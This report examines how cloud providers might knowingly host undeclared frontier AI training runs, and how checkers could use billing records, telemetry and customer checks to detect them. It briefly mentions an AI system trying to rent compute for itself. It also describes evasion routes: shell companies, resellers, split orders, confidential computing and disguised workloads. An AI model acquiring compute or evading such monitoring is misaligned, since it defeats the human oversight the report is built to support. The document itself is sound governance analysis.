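# Cloud providers as accomplices in undeclared frontier AI training

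## What an undeclared training run on rented compute is

An undeclared training run is the training of an AI model that goes unreported even though a law or agreement requires someone to report it. Many developers train their models on computers rented from a cloud provider. A developer with a run to hide may therefore need another company's chips, electricity and technicians, and that company may know a great deal about the job or almost nothing. The provider's share of the blame depends largely on what it knew, and someone outside both companies has to find that out.

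No agreement requiring states to declare training runs appears to be in force. The evidence on how such a requirement would work comes from related fields (export controls on chips, anti-money-laundering rules for banks, and cartel law) and from researchers' proposals for checking compliance with a future AI agreement.

### Why training takes so many chips, and why developers rent them

A modern AI model is a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets their values by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusting each number slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually start with pre-training, which gives the model general abilities from a huge body of text and other data, and then do post-training, which adapts it to particular tasks.

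The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. A frontier run uses about as much computation as it takes to train the largest models of its time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in the summer of 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip that rule-writers commonly use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format. One H100 running continuously would have needed nearly a century to train DeepSeek-V3.

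Developers spread a training run over thousands of chips. Each chip takes a share of the data or a part of the model, and the chips have to pool their corrections to the model at every step before they can go on, which creates a great deal of traffic between them. Running a finished model to answer users' questions, called inference, needs far less traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference by capping the capacity of the connections into and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that text can get out but training corrections cannot.

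A developer that needs a very large cluster for a few months and a modest one afterwards has little reason to buy the chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 of them would have cost some $300 million, not counting a building, a power supply or cooling. Renting also avoids the wait for a new data centre and leaves the owner with the chips when they go out of date. A tenant can also use chips in another country, which is convenient for both honest and dishonest customers.

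### The firms between the developer and the machines

"Cloud provider" can mean several different kinds of business. Hyperscalers, the few largest cloud firms, usually taken to include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run their own data centres, write much of the software their customers use and contract directly with large developers. Some also train models themselves or hold stakes in developers that do, so a customer may be a competitor or an investment. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave rent out mainly AI chips, often in big blocks on long contracts. Such a firm may depend on a handful of customers, so it can get to know them well but has a strong reason not to annoy them.

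A reseller buys capacity from another cloud and sells it under its own name. The reseller is then the customer of the company that operates the machines, and the developer's name may appear only in the reseller's records. The landlord of a data centre is even further removed from the developer, because it supplies floor space, power and cooling to a tenant who brings the chips.

These arrangements can be combined. A developer can rent from a reseller, which rents from a specialist AI cloud, which keeps its chips in a landlord's data center. Four firms are then involved in one training run, and the one that checked the customer's documents doesn't run the machines. A rule that puts a duty on "the provider" without specifying which firm it means will let each provider claim that the duty belongs to another.

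### What a duty to declare would look like

The most detailed text to work from is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival, and the agreement is meant to stop anyone from building it. The duty to declare training runs is one part of a much stricter scheme, which a coalition of states led by the United States and China would run through an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body.

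Article IV sorts training runs by size:

| Size of the run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before the start, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. The inspectorate can grant exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A developer cannot lower its total by switching number formats, because the count is the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations.

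The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility must then both approve the run in writing before it can start. During training, the inspectorate can demand copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

Article V also regulates the hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a job together. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must submit a register of its clusters with the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and it must update the register at least every 90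 days. The authors chose 16 as a compromise because few individuals own that many H100s and 16 would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s, but that finding one of 1,000 is uncertain and finding one of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Practically any firm that rents out AI chips in quantity would exceed the threshold of 16. The draft would leave its data centres in private hands, and customers, including those from countries outside the agreement, could keep renting machines, but the machines would be monitored. The checks that Article VII allows include a declaration by the cluster's operator of the jobs its chips are running. If a hidden run took place on a registered cluster, either the provider would have filed a false or incomplete declaration, or its customer would have deceived it.

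Who must report the run is less clear. Article IV puts the duty on the state, for runs by the state itself or by "any entity within its jurisdiction". With rented chips, the developer may be in one state and the data centre in another, and the draft's definitions don't explain whether a provider that only hosts a run conducts it. On a plain reading, the duty falls on the developer's state. Another clause covers the host's state, requiring any state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it. Someone writing a real rule would want to close that gap, since the host can shut the run down.

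This draft also differs from a simple duty to declare. Its ceiling lies below the 2025 frontier (the paper counts between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP), so a developer could not make a frontier run lawful by declaring it. But states could agree to declare large runs without setting any ceiling, and the paper itself proposes reaching the full agreement in stages that begin with transparency measures. The paper describes its numbers as best guesses. It also notes that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three a year, so a threshold that fits today will soon be too high.

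### Who wants such an agreement, and how far governments have got

Not everyone who favours slowing AI down by agreement supports this text. Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the milder argument that work on controlling AI needs time more than chips or money, and that the United States and China could create that time together. Others want verification tools first. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

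The skeptics mostly distrust the other side. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. It favors a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is less categorical, but warns that rivalry over hardware and military uses leaves any talks open to suspicion about intent, access and verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, cede the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse.

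McGuire's objection would be fatal to an agreement that rested on trust. Verification is meant to remove the need for trust, but most of it does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count chips and track them from the factory, because hidden data centres are hard to find. Data centres would then keep records of what their chips did, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the jobs to confirm that too few chip-hours were left over for a secret run. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research and development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from China and elsewhere, still describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause agreed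 today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors are available now, and Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, but it is unclear whether governments would let inspectors in.

As far as public statements show, official US-China talks had not reached the verification of training runs by early December 2026. In September the White House and China's State Council announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange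 practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange comes closest to verification, but comparing test methods does not tell either government what the other is training.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention training runs. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a weaker source, claims that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the Reuters account does not support this. Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments did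 disagree over rented computing that week, when China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new American restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The White House also has an accord with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones the White House announced on 3 December, which include an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls a month later. The milestones concern how companies monitor their own models and do not include declaring training runs to a government.

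### Accomplices, customer checks and leniency

An accomplice is someone who helps another person commit an offence. Legal systems differ on the details, but they generally require an act of help and some guilty state of mind, often knowledge of what the help was for. Renting out the chips is plainly help. Knowledge is harder to prove, because honest customers sign the same contract and a provider earns nothing by looking closely. Many laws therefore treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid proof of it. The MIRI draft touches on complicity between states in its rules on research. Article VIII forbids states to assist prohibited research, including by hosting it or providing controlled chips. The rule is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third.

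A know-your-customer (KYC) check means verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks carry out such checks under anti-money-laundering law. The check has to go beyond the name on the account to the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately owns or controls the customer. A shell account, held by a company that exists to hide the real customer, is meant to keep the check from getting that far. A KYC check also leaves a record, which may help a provider by showing that it asked sensible questions and received lies, or hurt it by showing that it had the answer on file all along.

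Leniency is immunity or a reduced penalty for a party to an offence that reports it, usually the first to do so. Competition authorities use it against cartels, whose members fix prices in secret and leave little evidence for outsiders to find. Each member knows that another could confess first and leave the rest to be penalised. Leniency suits cloud computing less well, because cartel members knowingly commit much the same offence, whereas a provider may have only suspicions to report and would lose a customer by reporting them. Leniency for firms also differs from protection for individual whistleblowers, and the draft has provisions for the latter.

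Anyone judging such a case, or writing the rule for it, needs answers to three questions. When are the signs a provider can see strong enough that it must know its customer is training a model the customer should have declared? When can a customer hide its identity, or the size of its run, from a provider that checks? And would a provider that has found out gain more by confessing first than by saying nothing and collecting the rent?

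## Work out what the run needs from the provider and what the provider sees

Someone checking a suspected run usually starts with an estimate of its size in FLOP or a customer's bill. Either can be used to work out how many chips the customer rented and for how long. The number of chips gives a fair idea of how many people at the provider had to handle the order, because customers don't rent 100,000 chips through a website.

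### From FLOP to chips, days and money

What one chip contributes to a run depends on its peak speed, the time it spends on the job and its utilisation, which is the share of peak speed it reaches in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and because machines fail. Dividing the size of the run by one chip's contribution gives the number of chips:

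chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A sensible reference run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the non-profit Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch still listed it as the largest known run. But developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 may well be several times larger.

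| Size of the run | H100s for 100 days | H100-hours | Rent at $2.74 an hour | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 347 million | $950 million | 185 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 6.9 million | $19 million | 3.7 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.7 million | $1.9 million | 0.4 MW |

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP was at the frontier in 2023. Epoch places the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above that size, and Meta's Llama-3 70B just below it. The smallest run in the table is equal to the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Training DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need roughly 870 H100s on the same assumptions.

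Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 56% and brings the reference run down to a little over 100,000 chips. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls vague. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It assumes even less for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. At 15%, the reference run would need about 386,000 chips.

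A practical approach is to calculate the compute twice, using 40% utilisation for a reasonable central estimate and 100% for the most a customer could have done with its chips. If a customer paid $30 million at $2.74 an hour, it bought about 11 million H100-hours. That is enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and at most about 4 × 10²⁵ at 100%. The bill alone therefore rules out a run the size of Grok 4, but not one the size of GPT-4.

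Published estimates of how many chips a run needs don't always match the formula. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US export control agency, estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, which matches the formula. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud providers could help to regulate AI, estimate that the same run needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives about 38,000.

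### What the chips cost to rent

The price in the table comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which reports an index of completed rentals from specialist AI clouds on 16 October 2026. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, which would raise the cost of the reference run to about $1.2 billion. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds and for more than $12 from hyperscalers. It gives Google Cloud's list price as about $11, at which a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $77 million instead of $19 million.

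A customer renting thousands of chips for months is unlikely to pay list price. Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* cites Bloomberg as saying that the vast majority of computing deals are made in private. The price agency Platts now publishes daily rental prices for four Nvidia chips, which should give a checker a better benchmark. But the contract is the only good evidence of what a particular customer paid, and a checker who divides a bill by the wrong price can get the number of chip-hours wrong by a factor of several.

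Changes in chip rents also significantly affect the cost of a run. In December 2023, Heim and Egan estimated that their 10²⁶ run would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. The same chip-hours would cost about $190 million at the October 2026 index price. Rents have recently been rising again. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, found that rents had risen since January by 35% for H100s and 120% for the newer B200s, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

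Using a newer chip changes the number of chips the run needs more than it changes the cost. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit format, so the reference run needs about 64,000 of them for 100 days at 40% utilisation, instead of 145,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys chip rental, gives a B200 price of $3.68 an hour for April 2026 in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At that price the run costs about $570 million. Rents have risen since, so a contract signed in the autumn would probably have cost more. A rule based on the number of chips will go out of date with each generation if it doesn't specify the chip model, so FLOP or total processing performance is a safer unit.

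The final training run is also only part of the computing a developer rents. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the firms never released. Denain and Wu warn that three companies are a small sample, and that a firm copying proven methods should need fewer experiments. A developer could also run its experiments elsewhere. But a provider that hosts the whole project will probably have seen months of smaller training jobs before the final run.

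### How a developer gets that many chips

Some providers will rent out an AI chip with hardly any human involvement. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* offers chips by the hour with a setup time of about 90 seconds and no contract. Akamai, a larger cloud company, lets customers sign up directly for machines with up to four small workstation chips, but they have to apply for machines with the more powerful RTX PRO 6000, according to *클라우드 GPU 요금*, the Korean version of its price page. Akamai's staff review new customers' accounts, and the company requires a contract before it will supply some chip models. Whether it offers a chip by the hour depends on the chip type, region and order size.

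The hyperscalers normally limit how many AI chips a new account can start. A customer who wants more asks for a higher quota, and often has to explain why. Even when the provider approves the request without much thought, it leaves a useful record of the customer's name, the date and the stated purpose.

Heim and Egan wrote in late 2023 that getting more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiating with the provider. They attributed this to the chip shortage, so the threshold may change with supply. The shortage has since returned, and SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100 rentals as sold out from February 2026 through April, the last month it lists. SemiAnalysis also writes in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it spends a good deal of time helping AI labs find capacity. A broker like that also knows what the customer wanted, so a checker can ask it.

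At the 512 mark, with H100s at 40% utilisation, the formula gives 57 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a year and a half for one of 10²⁵, and 77 years for the reference run. Developers can train for longer, and Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But they can't extend a run to 77 years, and a year and a half makes little sense in a field where a model goes out of date in months.

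For a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the developer needs about 37 eight-chip servers for 100 days. It could get them through a quota request and an ordinary business account. The provider's staff might never discuss what the servers were for, so the provider could truthfully say it didn't know. The $1.9 million bill would be good business for the provider but too small to attract much attention.

The 10²⁵ run needs about 360 such servers, all on one fast network. Heim and Egan point out that the network partly reveals the purpose. Copies of a finished model can run in separate data centres, so a customer who insists on fast links among thousands of chips is probably training something. The provider's sales engineers have to discuss the network to fill the order, so at least some of its staff will know that they are supplying a training cluster. They may still not know that the law requires anyone to report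 the run, or whether anyone has.

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP practically requires a purpose-built cluster. Amazon's clusters of rented H100s go up to 20,000 chips, according to IntuitionLabs, and the reference run would fill seven of them. Heim and Egan say that providers often design and build clusters for a particular customer, and that a provider and its customer would probably collaborate closely on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The best-known example is the Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch calls it the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. No provider would commit that much money to a tenant without understanding its business.

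For a new customer, then, a run starts to require the provider's knowing participation somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Running 512 H100s for 100 days gives about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a reasonable point to start asking questions. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it is hard to believe a provider that denies knowing it rented out a training cluster, unless the customer split the order between accounts or firms. Whether the provider knew that the run was undeclared, and not only that training was going on, is a separate question with its own legal tests.

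This reasoning does not hold for customers who already rent enormous amounts. At 40% utilisation, New Carlisle could complete the reference run in about three weeks, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in ten hours. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) expected the largest site to more than double that number by the end of 2026. A tenant of that size could carry out a run that would have been the largest in the world in early 2023 by moving some chips from one job to another, without a new order, a quota request or a conversation with the provider. Such tenants are not rare among leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some of them mainly use capacity rented from other companies, and Denain and Wu found that MiniMax buys all its research computing from cloud firms. A checker learns little from how these customers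 got their chips, and has to look at what the chips did.

### What the provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues sort the data that providers hold into four levels by how close it comes to the customer's work. The levels do not include names, addresses and payment details, which concern who the customer is.

**Billing records** show what hardware the customer ordered and how long it used it. Every provider keeps them because it needs them for invoicing, and Heim and colleagues consider them very hard or impossible for the customer to falsify. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the hours used gives the customer's compute budget, the most compute it can have used on any single run. Providers can calculate this continuously. Heim and Egan suggest warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a reporting threshold, so that the provider can finish its identity checks before the customer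 reaches the threshold. The provider also meters data entering and leaving the cluster, sometimes for billing, and knows which machines can reach each other over the fast network. Two groups of chips with no fast connection between them are unlikely to have worked on the same training run, although newer methods of distributed training are making that inference less reliable.

One large run and fifty small ones can produce the same invoice, so a checker needs to know how the chips behaved to tell them apart.

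**Cluster readings** help providers tell training from other workloads. Providers measure machines' power use and the traffic between them to keep the service running well. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in a repeating pattern, while little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A cluster answering users' questions steadily sends small replies to many addresses, and its activity often drops at night. Heim and Egan list these differences as possible warning signs. Software can learn to classify workloads from these readings, but its limits matter most when someone is trying to fool it.

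Power readings are the weaker of the two. A chip draws considerably more electricity when it is working than when it is idle, but its power use doesn't rise in proportion to the calculations it performs. Scher and Thiergart, who assume an opponent with the resources of a state, think it is probably difficult to classify a chip's work from power use and similar outside measurements. Heim and colleagues agree that a customer could alter its job to avoid detection, but think this would probably slow the job down. If it does, the customer pays for extra chip-hours, which the checker can see on the bill.

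**Chip readings** show how hard each chip's processing cores are working and how quickly data moves in and out of its memory. The provider can use them to replace the assumed 40% utilisation with a measured figure. Existing tools can collect these readings, but only some providers do so. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and report that they often already collected information about clusters and individual machines to understand and improve how customers' jobs ran. Because practice varies, the provider's monitoring policy is worth requesting early when judging a case. If its engineers were tuning the customer's training job every week, the provider can hardly claim that it saw only billing information.

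**Code and data** would settle most questions about a run, since they include the model's design, the training material and the settings for the job. Providers normally do not collect them. Under their usual terms, providers open customers' content only with permission, to keep the cluster working or when legally compelled, and many log which employees do so. Heim and colleagues treat routine inspection as unacceptable. Heim and Egan add that a requirement that intruded on customers' secrets would provoke the industry and make American clouds less attractive.

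None of the four levels shows whether the customer declared the run, which is the fact that matters most. A provider can learn that only from the customer or the government. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could demand proof of notification before granting access to enough chips for a run above the threshold. They also suggest collecting a statement of what the customer plans to do with the chips, then comparing it with the records. For example, if a customer says it is training several small models, the chips should have worked in several separate groups. If all of them exchanged data at the same rhythm for three months, the provider has a false statement on file and a good reason to ask again.

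A checker should ask for these records early. Heim and colleagues found that providers generally keep customer records for as long as the law or their own business requires. Tax and accounting rules usually require companies to keep invoices for years, but a provider has little reason to store second-by-second network readings from a cluster it has since rented to somebody else. A late request may produce proof of how many chips the customer had but not of how it used them.

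### Bare metal and confidential computing

Two common products reduce what the provider can see. Honest developers buy both to protect valuable models from theft, so buying either one is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

In ordinary cloud rental, the provider runs its own layer of software on each machine and gives the customer a virtual machine on top. The provider can easily measure what the chips are doing from that layer. In bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole physical machine and installs all the software, so the provider can't measure chip activity from inside the machine unless the customer agrees to run monitoring software. Massed Compute, for example, sells single-tenant physical servers "for extra privacy and security", with a setup time of one to three days.

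Heim and colleagues note that a provider without privileged access to a computer can still measure its power consumption and the data it sends to other computers, including where the data goes and when. The billing records are also unchanged. A bare-metal provider can therefore still calculate the customer's budget and recognise many of the outward signs of training, but it has to estimate utilisation from power and traffic.

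Confidential computing further protects content by keeping code and data in a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, where even the people who run the machine can't see them. Nvidia's H100 supports this, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. Heim and Egan describe some offerings as designed to make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's activities at the system level. With such a service, the provider can't open the customer's files when a regulator asks, even if it wants to. It still has the invoice, the power readings and the volume of traffic, because sealing a chip's contents doesn't hide that the chip is running.

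Confidential computing could also help the checker, though for now it takes away more evidence than it supplies. A sealed area can produce a signed statement about what ran inside it, so a customer could, for example, prove that a job stayed below a FLOP threshold without revealing its code. Heim and colleagues describe research on this but say that nobody has fully validated the techniques in commercial use, and that work on checking training jobs lags behind work on checking finished models. Scher and Thiergart add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

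When a reseller and a landlord are involved, the evidence is split among more firms. The reseller has the customer's stated purpose and payments, the operator has the hardware readings, and the landlord may have only a lease and an electricity meter. A checker who questions only one of them may get an honest account that reveals nothing unusual. The meter is still informative for the largest runs. Epoch's method for Grok 4, which counts the chips, the equipment around them and the cooling, gives an average of about 1.3 kilowatts per H100. On that basis the reference run draws 185 megawatts for 100 days, which a tenant cannot hide from the electricity supplier. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP draws under 4 megawatts, which looks like the load of any other modest data centre.

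### What Microsoft found in its own records

A 2025 case shows how much a provider can establish without opening a customer's files. It concerned military surveillance rather than training, but the provider was in much the same position. In August, the Guardian reported with two Israeli outlets that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft had already looked into the military's use of its products. In May it announced that it had found no evidence to date that the military had used them to harm people in Gaza, and acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

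After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had not looked at the customer's content, in line with its privacy commitments, and had worked from its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some subscriptions and services that a unit within the ministry had been using.

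Microsoft used records close to the billing level that Heim and colleagues describe, plus its staff's correspondence. The correspondence matters for a hidden training run because an order for thousands of connected chips generates months of emails between sales staff, engineers and the customer. Confidential computing does not hide those emails, and they may show what the provider's staff thought the cluster was for.

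The case is less encouraging about whether a provider will investigate. Microsoft had its own invoices and correspondence all along, but the findings came only after journalists published a specific allegation. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which he said drew partly on outside sources with information that Microsoft could not access, in part because of its commitments to customers.

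## Identify who is behind the account

Microsoft at least knew which ministry was paying its invoices. In a hidden training run, the customer named on the invoice may be a front company, and the provider's records may not identify who is behind it. A checker who has worked out the size of the cluster still has to find out who the model was for.

Banks have long dealt with this problem, because money launderers also open accounts in other people's names. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts their know-your-customer procedure to computing and lists what a provider could ask a customer that wants enough chips for a frontier run.

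### How a KYC check works for compute

A KYC check starts with the customer's legal identity. Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors and managers, and compare them with government registries and sanctions lists. This exposes invented companies and sanctioned companies that apply under their own names. It also shows the company's age, and a firm that registered last month would need to explain why it wants 3,000 connected chips. Egan and Heim add that an AI system trying to rent computers for itself should fail the check, because it would not be a legal entity. A shell company passes because it is legally registered, which proves only that somebody filed the forms.

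The provider then looks for the beneficial owner. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. American banks have had to identify such people since 2018. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), they must name every individual with a stake of 25% or more, plus one person who runs the company. This rule catches a Singapore company whose owner is the founder of an AI developer in another country. It works less well on a company with five equal owners, because each holds only 20%. The bank then has only the name of the manager, who may be a hired director who doesn't know what the company is for. The provider should therefore add up the stakes of relatives and business partners, and ask who appointed the director.

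The provider also needs something to check the customer's answers against. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected the United States to have a register of company owners from January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, so a provider cannot use it to check what a Delaware company says about its owners.

Ownership matters less for compute than for bank accounts, because a developer can pay an unrelated firm to rent the chips, train the model and hand over the weights. The KYC form should therefore include a question about who will receive the trained model.

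The source of payment is often harder to disguise than the paperwork. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million at the October 2026 index price, and a shell company has no income of its own, so someone else must supply the money. Egan and Heim list an unclear source of funds as a warning sign, and suggest that a customer who cannot explain it could lose access. The provider can check whether the payer is the company that signed the contract, and whether that company's accounts could support the bill. The customer's bank will have done its own KYC check, but on the owner of the account, not on what the money was buying. An investor with a plausible reason to fund a start-up can also be the hidden customer, and a bank transfer looks the same in both cases.

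Next the customer states its intended use. Egan and Heim admit that such statements are hard to verify, so the provider has to compare them with its own records of the cluster. They also consider it a warning sign when a customer requests far more compute than today's leading models need.

All these answers go out of date. Egan and Heim want the provider to check again when a new contract takes the customer over the threshold, when the customer buys more than its stated project needs, or when a cluster rented to answer users' questions begins to behave like one used for training. A change of owner should also prompt a check, because buying a company with a good record is an easy way to get a clean account. American bank regulation is moving the other way, with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, proposing on 17 November 2026 to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from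 verifying owners every time an existing customer opens another account. That may be reasonable for a company opening a second current account, but a cloud customer's second order can be a hundred times the size of its first, so the provider should at least ask who owns the company now.

Resellers weaken all of these checks. A reseller is a real company with real owners, it pays from its own account, and it can truthfully give its purpose as resale. The operator of the machines can run a flawless KYC check on the reseller and learn nothing about the developer. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate the firms to which a customer sublets its compute "where relevant". Such an investigation is nearly always relevant for a large order, and a contract can require the reseller to hand over its customers' details as a condition of supply. A checker should ask the reseller and the operator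 for their files on the same day, before either can change its records to match the other's.

How carefully providers do this depends on enforcement. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Compliance cost financial institutions in the United States an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim think that compute providers would pay far less, because only a few customers rent enough for a frontier run. That is plausible at the threshold they proposed, but the cost would rise quickly if the threshold were lowered.

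### From a research proposal to a federal rule

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have required US providers to check any customer, American or foreign, whose total FLOP approached the level of GPT-4. Providers would have kept records and reported customers that matched a government list of high-risk features to the Department of Commerce. Egan and Heim also thought the scheme might cover large technology companies that train on their own machines and so have no outside provider to check them. They opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese customers. They argued that a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported one, and that a ban would push customers towards suppliers that the United States cannot monitor.

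In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed making US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with the potential to help in cyberattacks. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which had called for these reports, provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. No other federal proposal seems to have come so close to making cloud providers declare their customers' training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and it is unclear whether it ever formally withdrew the proposal.

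California's legislature tried something similar for domestic customers too. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, had a clause on companies that operate computing clusters of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and source of payment;
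- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
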